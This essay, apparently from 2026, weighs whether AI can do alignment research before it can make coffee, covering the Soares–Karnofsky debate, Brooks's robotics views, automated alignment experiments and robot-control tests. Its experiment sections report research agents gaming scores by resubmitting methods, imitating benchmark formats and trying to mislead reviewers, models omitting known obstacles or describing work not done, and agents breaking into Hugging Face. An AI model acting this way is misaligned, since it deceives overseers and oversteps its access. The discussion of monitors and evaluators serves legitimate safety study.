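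Karnofsky proposed that AI-led alignment papers should change Soares's view. He said his own view should change if work with AIs as lead authors became about as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, while nothing comparable appeared in alignment. Comparing alignment with other fields in this way helps distinguish a special difficulty with alignment from a general lack of research ability.

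A later reviewer of the post sided partly with Soares. The reviewer argued that even purely mental work involves planning how to think and reflecting on one's methods. Karnofsky was relying on imitation good enough to be useful but too poor to be dangerous, and the reviewer thought it unclear whether such a level existed. The reviewer also questioned Karnofsky's assumption of a "small amount" of reinforcement learning, given the success of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. This matters because Karnofsky and Soares agree that ambitious training on outcomes pushes AIs harder towards the worrying subgoals than imitation does.

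None of this teaches the network to control hands. From accounts of Alice making coffee, it would learn that she fills the kettle before she switches it on, but not how her fingers close around the handle. If the run worked as the two men assumed, it would produce a first-rate alignment researcher that had never practised moving anything. Soares disputes whether that researcher would be safe, but it would still have learned to do alignment research before learning to do a simple, long physical task.

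### Wanting, and being asked

In November 2023 Soares made a broader claim about long tasks of every kind, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. A system "wants" an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside the system. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

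Soares considers this almost the same thing as being good at long tasks. He argues that the world is large and keeps disrupting plans, so whatever succeeds probably has a general ability to overcome obstacles and return to its target each time. He added, acknowledging that he argued for this even less, that the target need not be the one its makers intended. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, but people invented birth control.

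Someone working in a stranger's kitchen meets many small obstacles, such as an unfamiliar hob or a missing filter. If Soares is right, an AI that could complete a long research project would already have the persistence needed to deal with them.

Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that a system might be very good at saying which action would produce the most X without wanting X, and might answer equally well if asked about Y. Language models already suggest ways around obstacles when prompted to. If that counts as wanting, users can change what a model wants by changing the prompt, whereas the usual arguments for danger depend on wants that people can't control or test. He didn't see why a book series with foreshadowing would be hard to write without wanting, since a writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then plant the hints. He asked Soares to name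 a task that AI couldn't do until it wanted things.

He agreed that more powerful systems would be more likely to want things, but doubted that the task's length was the reason. A system that earned high reward in many different settings might come to want reward, or something that usually accompanied it.

One commenter defended Soares with an argument he had made elsewhere. A biologist can't plan in advance for every possible result of every experiment, because the possibilities multiply too fast, so a workable plan needs someone to interpret the results as they come in. But a person can ask the model what to do next after each result. Another commenter imagined a six-month project in which human reviewers rated each hour of an AI's work by how promising it looked and never rewarded the final outcome. Such an AI might work towards a distant goal while aiming only for the next rating, although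 nobody in the thread could show how much this would reduce performance.

Christiano's reply seems stronger when the task is making coffee. A model can direct a robot by answering "what should it do next?" every few seconds, and the result doesn't depend on whether the model wants coffee. philh tried much the same procedure in the London flat, with human hands instead of a robot, and the failures were mostly in seeing and exploring.

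Physical persistence can also come from a very simple control system. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, built a robot called Allen that kept returning to its target without a central planner. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes its three layers of control. The lowest treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, which weakened with the square of the distance. The second made the robot wander. The third chose a distant place and headed for it, and whenever the lower layers pushed the robot off course, it measured how far the robot had actually moved and sent a correction. By Soares's definition, Allen wanted to cross the room. Soares allows that wanting comes in degrees, so Allen is not a counterexample, but it shows that a machine can keep pursuing one physical target without being able to do any research.

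Whether handling obstacles is a single skill that serves many tasks is partly an empirical question. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, which tests how well AI systems fix faults in real software. Statistically, the simple test accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in SWE-bench scores. But stronger models tend to be better at almost everything, and that alone could produce a high correlation between two unrelated skills. SWE-bench also covers only software, so the result doesn't show whether a model that adapts well when fixing a program would also adapt well in a physical task, such as fixing a tap.

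### Getting hold of a body

An AI that is good enough at removing obstacles might treat its own lack of physical skill as one more obstacle. Soares made a related point in 2021 in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his response to a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. He cared little whether an AI had a motor system or only produced designs for people to build, because it could affect the world either way. He noted that anyone with an internet connection can hire people for physical work without meeting them.

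Carlsmith wondered whether an AI might do complicated things without such general ability. Squirrels hide nuts for the winter but may take no other sensible precautions, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, carries out clever plans that wouldn't transfer to anything else. Soares agreed that such a narrow system would be the best hope if it could do something that saved the world, but he didn't expect one to be feasible.

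Soares's reason was that to design something that works, a system has to concentrate on the details that affect the outcome, which he calls planning. Suppose a network learns to predict the positions of an enzyme's atoms, and training penalises its average error over all of them. Most of the atoms are moving around in the middle, and only a few at the binding site determine whether the enzyme works. Nearly everything the network learns will be about the atoms that don't determine this.

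The example also applies to robots. A network that predicts video of a kitchen could get the walls, worktop and light right but still be wrong about the millimetre where a finger meets a handle. A capable planner would identify that millimetre as important and could request touch sensors, choose better training data or design a more useful simulator. So the shared core could help an AI acquire motor skill, even though it doesn't contain any.

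How much this weakens the case for research coming first depends on what the AI is allowed to use. It can hire a person in minutes, but then the person supplies the physical skill. It can direct a pretrained policy quickly if a good one exists. Training a new controller takes longer, because the AI needs robots and recordings, and it can't speed up physical practice by thinking harder. It might need fewer recordings than human engineers would, but someone would still have to build and maintain the robots.

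The possibility that AI could speed up robotics counts most against the claim that AI will set the direction of alignment research before it can make coffee. Training a controller to reach a stated success rate is a set problem with a clear score, so an AI at the middle grade of research contribution might be able to do much of that work. By the time AI reached the highest grade, its predecessors could have been improving robots for years. The possibility counts less against the claim that AI will assist researchers, or solve set problems in alignment, before it can make coffee.

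### Bodies first

Brooks's early papers support the opposite order. His 1990 "physical grounding hypothesis" holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world, so its builder must connect it to sensors and motors and build it from the bottom up. He wrote that "typed input and output are no longer of interest" because they are not physically grounded.

Brooks argued from the same evolutionary history that Moravec used. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and fish and other vertebrates about 550 million years ago. Writing has existed for less than 5,000 years, under 1/700,000 of the time since the first cells. Moravec had inferred that reasoning would be easier to give a computer than movement and sensing. Brooks concluded instead that language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple", but only once a creature can move around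 a changing world and sense it well enough to survive.

We can't decide between them from evolutionary history alone, and Brooks knew it. He considered the objection that evolution sped up once symbols appeared, so engineers could start with symbols and skip the earlier stages. He answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. That was good evidence about how to build a robot, but it left open whether a machine without a body could reason well about subjects that don't involve one.

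Language models have since settled much of that question. They take and produce typed text, and they write software and prove theorems without sensors or motors, so the physical grounding hypothesis was wrong to make these a condition for this kind of intelligence. The models may well get their grounding indirectly, from the people who wrote the text, but a hypothesis revised to allow this no longer implies that an AI must master kitchen tasks before it can do research.

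A narrower claim in the same paper has held up better. Brooks wrote that without careful grounding, symbols would be mismatched to a robot's sensors and motors. In tests by Berman and colleagues, language models had trouble with a robot's joints, which fits this claim.

*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to two of Brooks's other early papers, accepts that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but argues that the environment need not be physical. An operating system or a database can serve as the environment, and experiments there cost less and need less expertise. This suits alignment research particularly well, because the neural networks it studies are software, so an AI can work on them directly.

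*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) distinguishes being situated, which means responding to the here and now, from being embodied, which means having a body whose actions feed straight back into its sensations. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither. A talking robot face that responds to the person in front of it is situated but hardly embodied. Brooks believes current training methods are meant to cancel out a robot's forces and inertia, which reduces the robot to an app "with legs and arms".

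He made the longer case in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, written in September 2025. In his January summary, he says the companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing, and he is confident that both will remain true for the next ten years. He also suspects, less confidently, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. GEN-1's success with boxes and phones three months later is some evidence against that suspicion. It doesn't refute his claims about dexterity, by which he means feats such as grasping objects without seeing them and handling several small things in one hand.

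Brooks dates his predictions and reviews them in public, so readers can check his view against what has happened. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* updates the robotics entries to the middle of 2026.

| Brooks's claim or prediction | Made in | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence needs grounding through sensors and motors | 1990 | Broken by language models, at least for reasoning and software |
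| Ungrounded symbols will not fit a robot's sensors and motors | 1990 | Mostly holding where models control joints directly |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use by 2025 | 2018 | Too optimistic, in Brooks's own judgement: fluent speech arrived, but not lasting memory |
| No laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home before 2026 | 2018 | Held; Brooks knew of no such demonstration by mid-2026 |
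| No deployed robot that carries parcels from van to hallway before 2028 | 2018 | Brooks declared it safe 18 months early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available between 2030 and 2040 | 2018 | Open |
| Robot dexterity in use still "pathetic" beside human hands beyond 2036 | 2025 | Open |

Brooks's robot predictions look good, but he is the one judging them. Most of them are also only that something will not happen before a certain year, and a forecaster can score well on such predictions by being pessimistic. He has unusual experience, because he founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, but he also has a commercial interest, because his current company sells wheeled robots for warehouses and factories. He says the "homes" in humanoid demonstration videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around, which is specific enough for others to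 check.

Brooks admits that in 2018 he had no idea language models were coming, although he did predict that some big new thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023. Even so, he expected a good conversational agent to be in use by 2025, an expensive robot that could get around an ordinary home no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seemed as intelligent and attentive as a dog no earlier than 2048. Conversation falls far short of research, but by then even the best-known advocate of building AI from the body up expected machines to be good at conversation years before they could get around a home.

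## What can AI contribute to alignment research in 2026?

### Everyday help

By late 2026 AI systems were helping researchers a great deal, but mostly by assisting, the lowest grade of help. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, which cover coding agents. These are language models that write and run programs, look at the results and choose the next step. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in September the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then its agents were working about three eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked.

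Hours of work are a poor guide to results, so OpenAI also estimates how often the agents succeed. Its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) puts their success rate at 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. In the six months to September, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

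The agents' success also varied by task. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them. A Russian news report on the same figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives 29 per cent for building the environments in which developers train and test models. This weakness matters for alignment because researchers need such environments to find out whether a model cheats or deceives. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so the trend since March is uncertain.

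None of these success rates is for alignment research alone. OpenAI says the human effort it documents in safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September, through new hires and transfers, and that growth sped up after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. So the company still needed human safety researchers. The same Russian report covers interviews about who had the main ideas behind OpenAI's two latest flagship models. Safety researchers credited people with all of the ideas and said the models had helped carry them out. Staff who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, had developed some of their solutions jointly with an agent, and one staff member said the agent had suggested important ideas.

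### Ten alignment failures

The best evidence about the middle grade, solving set problems, is an experiment from August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to find ways of retraining smaller models so that they misbehave less. They chose ten failures:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
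- obeying jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in a disguise that gets past a model's restrictions
- following instructions that someone has hidden in a document or web page
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

Each failure had its own target model, with between two and seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by 2026 standards. The system worked on one failure at a time, as follows:

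1. Four "librarian" agents read the literature and write a shared survey of earlier methods.
2. Five research agents begin work in parallel. Each reads the survey, a forum where the agents post their findings, and a leaderboard of results so far. It then searches the web and ranks a few methods it might try.
3. The agent describes its chosen method in a short paper that contains no results. The system freezes the text, so the agent can't change its reasons after it sees the score.
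4. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects any method that copies behaviour from a stronger model or uses benchmark data. Another monitor rejects the method if the code differs from the paper.
5. The method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
6. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result. The agent then starts afresh, with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

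The agents repeat the last five steps for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stop rising.

Three to five benchmarks measure each failure. For each one, the evaluator calculates how much of the room for improvement the method has used:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A value of 1 means perfect behaviour on that benchmark and 0 means no change. The agent's overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which prevents it from doing well by fixing only some of the benchmarks. For example, a method that closes 0.9, 0.6 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks scores zero, even though the ordinary average is 0.5. The evaluator also disqualifies a method if the model becomes clearly worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions.

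The agents are told which benchmarks count towards their score but never see the test questions. They are not told that another, held-out benchmark exists, and the operating system blocks their access to that benchmark's data.

Scores rose for all ten failures, and each time the top method on the leaderboard also beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The retrained models also did better in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvements were partial, though. In two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

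To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, the human ideas were very easy to beat, because none both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

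The contest favoured the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods per failure and saw a score for each one, whereas the people submitted an idea and could not revise it. The best of 150 noisy results will also look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. But the agents' advantage is real when trials are cheap, because an agent with mediocre judgement about any single idea can still find a good method if it can afford to test all its ideas. At $4 an hour each, five agents cost about $130 over 6.4 hours, excluding the graphics processors, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

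Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Both groups still relied on human ideas, however, because every run in both groups began with a survey of work that people had done, and the agents mostly stuck to it. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of one known approach, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. Without the survey, the score on sycophancy fell from 29 to 21 per cent, although this was a single run.

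They could produce novel methods. When a judging model accepted only methods it considered new, its average novelty rating for the winning methods rose above its average for the human ideas. The new method for power seeking did much better in Petri's audits, but the one for sycophancy did worse.

In the test closest to what AI companies would need, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which ranks slightly above it on a general index of ability. After some 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scores 72 per cent. The best data set had only about 2,400 examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on the same audit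 used to judge its success, so the result doesn't show that it did nine-tenths of Anthropic's alignment work.

Some of the agents cheated. A monitor that read their records after the main runs flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In others it had imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. The low rate is reassuring, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

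### When nobody supplies the score

In the August experiment, the evaluator judged the agents' work, so they never had to decide for themselves whether it was good. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks that its own staff perform, which do require that judgment. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked each result against a list of what Epoch expects from an employee, and the score is the share of items the result satisfied.

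The two leading models averaged 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. The models may also have earned their points on the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

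In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful human researcher would probably have wondered why so many answers were blank. In alignment research, the same mistake could make a model look safe because it was cut off before it could misbehave.

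In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models met the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

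The total failure sounds slightly worse than it is, since a test that excludes the tasks models pass will contain only tasks they fail. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because a model could do it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

Even so, the faults Hong describes help explain why agents did so well in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The system made agents try again until time ran out, so relying on a first attempt did little harm. A separate evaluator chose the winner, so agents' preference for their own work did not affect the result. Reusing existing ideas is fine if one of them, with some adjustment, is good enough. The experiment's designers supplied much of the judgement the models lacked, which is a sensible way to get useful work out of them, but someone has to build the evaluator first.

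An evaluator isn't always enough, either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a recently published technique that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time, whereas 150 half-hour trials in the August experiment add up to 75 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both reran nearly identical experiments to get better scores by chance, which was also the most common form of cheating in the August experiment.

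The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because papers mostly describe ideas that worked, and many human researchers given the same task would have found nothing comparable. But the models didn't only lack ideas; they were also poor at making a known idea work. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still fell short of its results.

A test in other sciences gives some sense of how closely people would have to check longer projects. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. The systems produced 135 papers, and none met all the conditions set by the people who posed the problems. Of these papers, 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, usually because they described work that the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra had 11 papers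 without such violations, far more than any other system. However, it also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact counts may be somewhat unreliable.

### Research that experiments can't check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it, which helps describe where automated research should work and where it may not. In "number-go-up" work, people ask whether a clear measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts, or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, they can't rely mainly on experiments or proofs, so they have to judge the argument itself. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate, where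 people have been much worse at reaching agreement and making clear progress.

Much alignment research is empirical. Carlsmith counts this work as normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it. The August experiment was easier still, since the agents were trying to raise a number. Other questions are conceptual, such as how much a model's good behaviour in tests should reassure us about a later model that can recognise a test and has far more power outside it. Experiments on today's models are relevant to this question, but someone has to judge how relevant.

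Success at empirical work may not carry over to work that is harder to check, because of how models are trained. A developer can reward a model for a correct proof or for an experiment whose result others can reproduce. But if the only test of an argument is whether people find it convincing, training will also reward bad arguments that convince them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AISI, 2026) centres on this problem, which applies even to models that are not trying to sabotage anything. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones they miss.

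They give a small example of an apparently routine task that requires judgement. An agent writing a test for scheming, or the pursuit of a hidden goal, might call the file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the name, it would reveal what the researchers are looking for, and the result would be worthless even though the code ran perfectly.

Another of their examples concerns adding up evidence. Suppose that a company runs five tests on a new model, and that each would miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five tests miss it is

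0.2^5 = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,000. If the tests all have the same blind spot, the chance is still 20 per cent, more than 600 times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect blind spots to be more alike when copies of one AI design all the tests. Every individual result could be correct and the overall conclusion could still be badly wrong.

Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to make the conceptual work easier to judge. Thousands of automated researchers could test ways for AIs to help people find flaws in an argument, or study how a model's behaviour on checkable tasks relates to its behaviour on uncheckable ones. He also points out that poor evaluation holds back other sciences and AI development, so companies have commercial reasons to improve it.

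Bowkis and colleagues accept that these are the main options but think both are harder than they look. To show that good work on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones, researchers would need some way to check the uncheckable ones. They add that science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it, as they did with physicists' belief in the luminiferous aether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Alignment researchers might not get that chance if the mistake leads a company to release a dangerous system. Carlsmith's plan looks like a good use of automated researchers, but nobody has yet shown that it would produce conceptual work we could trust.

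### Is a better benchmark score progress?

A sceptic could go further and say that the August experiment wasn't alignment research in any important sense. The agents raised scores on public benchmarks. A benchmark for deception measures a model's answers to particular questions, and a model could learn to give better answers without becoming more honest in general. We also care most about systems that could do serious damage, and we can't safely test those by letting them misbehave.

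Chen and colleagues anticipated much of this. The agents' methods mostly did well on the held-out benchmark and in Petri's open-ended conversations, where they should have done poorly if the agents had only been teaching the models to pass tests. When the researchers let agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests that researchers can use these checks to distinguish a narrow trick from a broader change. Some of the failures are also real problems for people who use AI today. A model that stops obeying instructions hidden in a web page does more of what its users intend, which is the aim of alignment research.

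The reply works for the ten failures but doesn't answer the harder part of the objection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks are only stand-ins for how a model behaves in use, and they didn't check whether the gains survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. Agents also can't work on a failure that nobody has learned to measure. More dangerous failures might appear only after days of independent work, so each trial would take far longer than 30 minutes, and trying 150 methods would be much more expensive.

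Much therefore depends on who designs the measurements. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), published in October, found that when agents and people create benchmarks together, people are still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that agents were poor at locating cheating within a piece of work. Together with OpenAI's 29 per cent success rate for building environments, this suggests that agents are weakest at making the tests that the August experiment took as given.

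### A verdict for each grade

AI has clearly reached the assisting grade. Its help is uneven and people still have to check it, but when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power.

By August 2026, AI had also reached the grade of solving set problems, for alignment problems that could be scored quickly and reliably. The answer should be more cautious if the model must solve the problem alone, without an elaborate system of monitors and evaluators around it. The November models are still unreliable at judging and reporting their own results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles when describing their work. Those obstacles can be the most important thing to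 report about an alignment experiment.

There is no good evidence that AI can set the direction of alignment research. To pass Karnofsky's test, an AI would have to be the leading contributor to a respectable alignment paper. The agents in the August experiment wrote 1,601 short papers, but people chose the failures, the benchmarks and the rules, and interpreted the results. AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, which shows they can have original ideas, but people had already posed those questions and a computer can check the proofs.

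Direct tests of research judgement are of limited help. Anthropic has a benchmark called TASTE for judgement about AI safety research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, newer models do worse on TASTE than older ones once a shortcut is removed, and some score below chance. Random guessing would score at chance, so these models may be consistently choosing different answers from the people who wrote the key. The field is unsettled enough that the models' answers could sometimes be right. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than their agents at telling which ideas deserve attention. One pretraining researcher there agreed, but was not at all confident that this would last long.

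## What physical tasks can AI do in 2026?

The general-purpose models that help with research, such as Claude and GPT, can also control robots, although nobody designed them for it. They now compete with robot-trained models, which learn mainly from recordings of physical work. To pass the coffee test, either kind would have to work in an unfamiliar place, complete many dependent steps, manage without human help and succeed most of the time. Many results from 2026 meet one or two of these conditions and are easy to overinterpret.

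### Claude at the controls

In July, Anthropic published the broadest test of general-purpose models, by Berman and colleagues. They connected twelve models to several bodies, nearly always in simulation. The easiest tasks were toy problems, such as keeping a pendulum upright, and TwinFlipper, a new pinball-like game that no model had seen in training. In the harder tasks, the models controlled the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 joints; the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29; and a Franka Panda arm bolted down in a kitchen.

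Depending on the test, the model controlled the body directly, wrote a Python program to control it, trained its own controller, or directed a pretrained policy. For the legged robots, the researchers paused the simulator between commands. They ran 35 trials for most combinations of model and task.

Newer models did much better overall. Claude Opus 4 had a composite score of 0.115 and Claude Mythos Preview had 0.389, averaged across the bodies and tasks, excluding navigation. The score isn't a success rate, because it averages tasks as different as balancing a pendulum and putting a plate on a stove. Berman and colleagues found that the robot's body and the control interface affected the score as much as the choice of model did.

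How well the models controlled legged robots depended heavily on the interface. The best Claude models wrote programs that kept the Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. Opus 4.6 could keep the robot balanced when controlling it directly, but couldn't make it stand up. No model ever got the humanoid up from the floor.

Models that trained their own controllers did no better at getting the humanoid to stand up. But each session lasted only four hours, and the network could have at most 200,000 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about what a model could do with a month and a lot of computing power.

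The robot arm test is a better guide to whether AI could make coffee, because the hard parts of making coffee are reaching, gripping and placing. The test used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Each model received images of the scene and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and output seven numbers describing how the hand should move. Each model had 200 trials, and success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5 per cent (11 trials).

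Many of these failures occurred because the models failed to locate objects. In one variation, the model could move a small red cross over the gripper's camera image and query which object lay at that point and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 per cent. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects carried similar information but made little difference, so the models seem to have needed exact information about one point more than a more detailed image.

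General-purpose models can do far better on LIBERO when they get exact information about the whole scene. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports 88.2 per cent success after one round of human feedback. Its agents wrote and revised their own programs and could read the state of the simulated scene directly. A robot in a stranger's kitchen can't do that, so the result shows that these models can plan the tasks well, but not whether they could see well enough to do them.

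AI models also write better programs for controlling robots when people supply the building blocks. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes CaP-X, a test in which twelve models wrote such programs. None matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, and even the best failed without human-designed building blocks. More computation during the attempt helped narrow the gap.

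The same models can be very fast when the robot already moves well. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone with a robot dog in a project called Fetch, completed a set of tasks about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had less than a year earlier. It still struggled with the fetching, which required moving a beach ball precisely.

### Supervising another model

A household robot would probably come with a pretrained policy, so it matters whether a language model can use one well. Berman and colleagues paired the language models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. At each step, MolmoAct proposed a movement and the language model accepted, edited or replaced it. Every language model did far better this way than when it controlled the arm without MolmoAct.

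But every pairing also did worse than MolmoAct alone, so a capable supervisor can easily hurt performance on tasks that the policy already knows. Mythos Preview, the strongest model elsewhere in the study, did worse here than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode too many good suggestions.

The researchers then made three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete on its own. Older Claude models kept accepting its proposals about as often as before. Opus 4.5 and later models were better at recognising that the proposals were failing, though only Mythos Preview completed a significant share of the tasks. With only 36 trials per model, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, a general-purpose supervisor would be most useful when a policy meets things it has never handled, and an unfamiliar kitchen is likely to contain some.

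### Losing track of the room

Berman and colleagues also let the models steer the four-legged robot using a ready-made walking controller, so the models didn't have to work out how to move its legs. The eleven tasks included finding a table marked with a blue X, getting through a maze, and returning to the start after all the markers had disappeared. Mythos Preview scored highest, with 54 out of 100.

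The models could do simple navigation but failed when they had to keep track of a layout for a long time or plan a whole route in advance. In one task, they saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write every movement command before the robot set off. Mythos Preview did this well after one practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded in any trial, even after twenty practice runs.

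On a real Go2 robot, no model completed a loop of an office hallway. Some walked the robot past the opening to the next corridor, while others treated the turn as complete before making it. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and rushed the robot at the door until someone stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin and judged it to be safely off to the left, but the robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

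These failures can still fit the view that AI lacks only bodily skill, even though the walking controller supplied the movement, because bodily skill here includes seeing. A compass reading, which is a single number, improved the results of every model that had one, and that points to a problem with perception. The reading would not have helped a model that had lost track of its task.

However, when the researchers deleted most of the earlier interaction in the arm tasks, keeping the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve, only Opus 4.6 got significantly worse. The models were mostly reacting to the last few steps and had built up little understanding of the whole episode. Reacting to recent steps may be enough for putting a plate on a stove, but someone making coffee has to remember which cupboards they have already opened.

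General-purpose models had shown similar weaknesses before. In late 2025, *Butter-Bench* (2025) tested whether they could direct a robot in a home or office, with tasks such as finding a package that contained butter. The robot was a vacuum cleaner with a camera and a laser scanner, and the tasks did not require hands. Jacobs reports in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40 per cent and people scored 95 per cent. One model just spun the robot in place. Developers have since replaced all the models in that test, so its scores do not describe current models.

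In December 2026, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read a description of the situation, but when they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and could fail as a result. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The paper deliberately used situations likely to cause trouble, so this is not the rate to expect in a real household.

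### Real arms in the autumn

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and roboticists soon found that it could control robot arms directly. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Astra specifies the exact positions for the gripper to move to, whereas earlier language models mostly gave instructions to a robotics model. Using a cheap arm and some brushes, it painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, and the result was very good after five tries. It also briefly led RoboDojo, a robotics benchmark, ahead of specialised models from Physical Intelligence and the Allen Institute for AI.

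Astra's lead depended on the choice of tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looked at the 42 tasks behind the score. Astra excelled at tasks that needed some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise handling, where the best robot-trained models did better. With a couple more precision tasks, another model might have come first. Making coffee requires both general knowledge and precision, because the robot has to recognise an unfamiliar coffee maker and then fit a filter into it.

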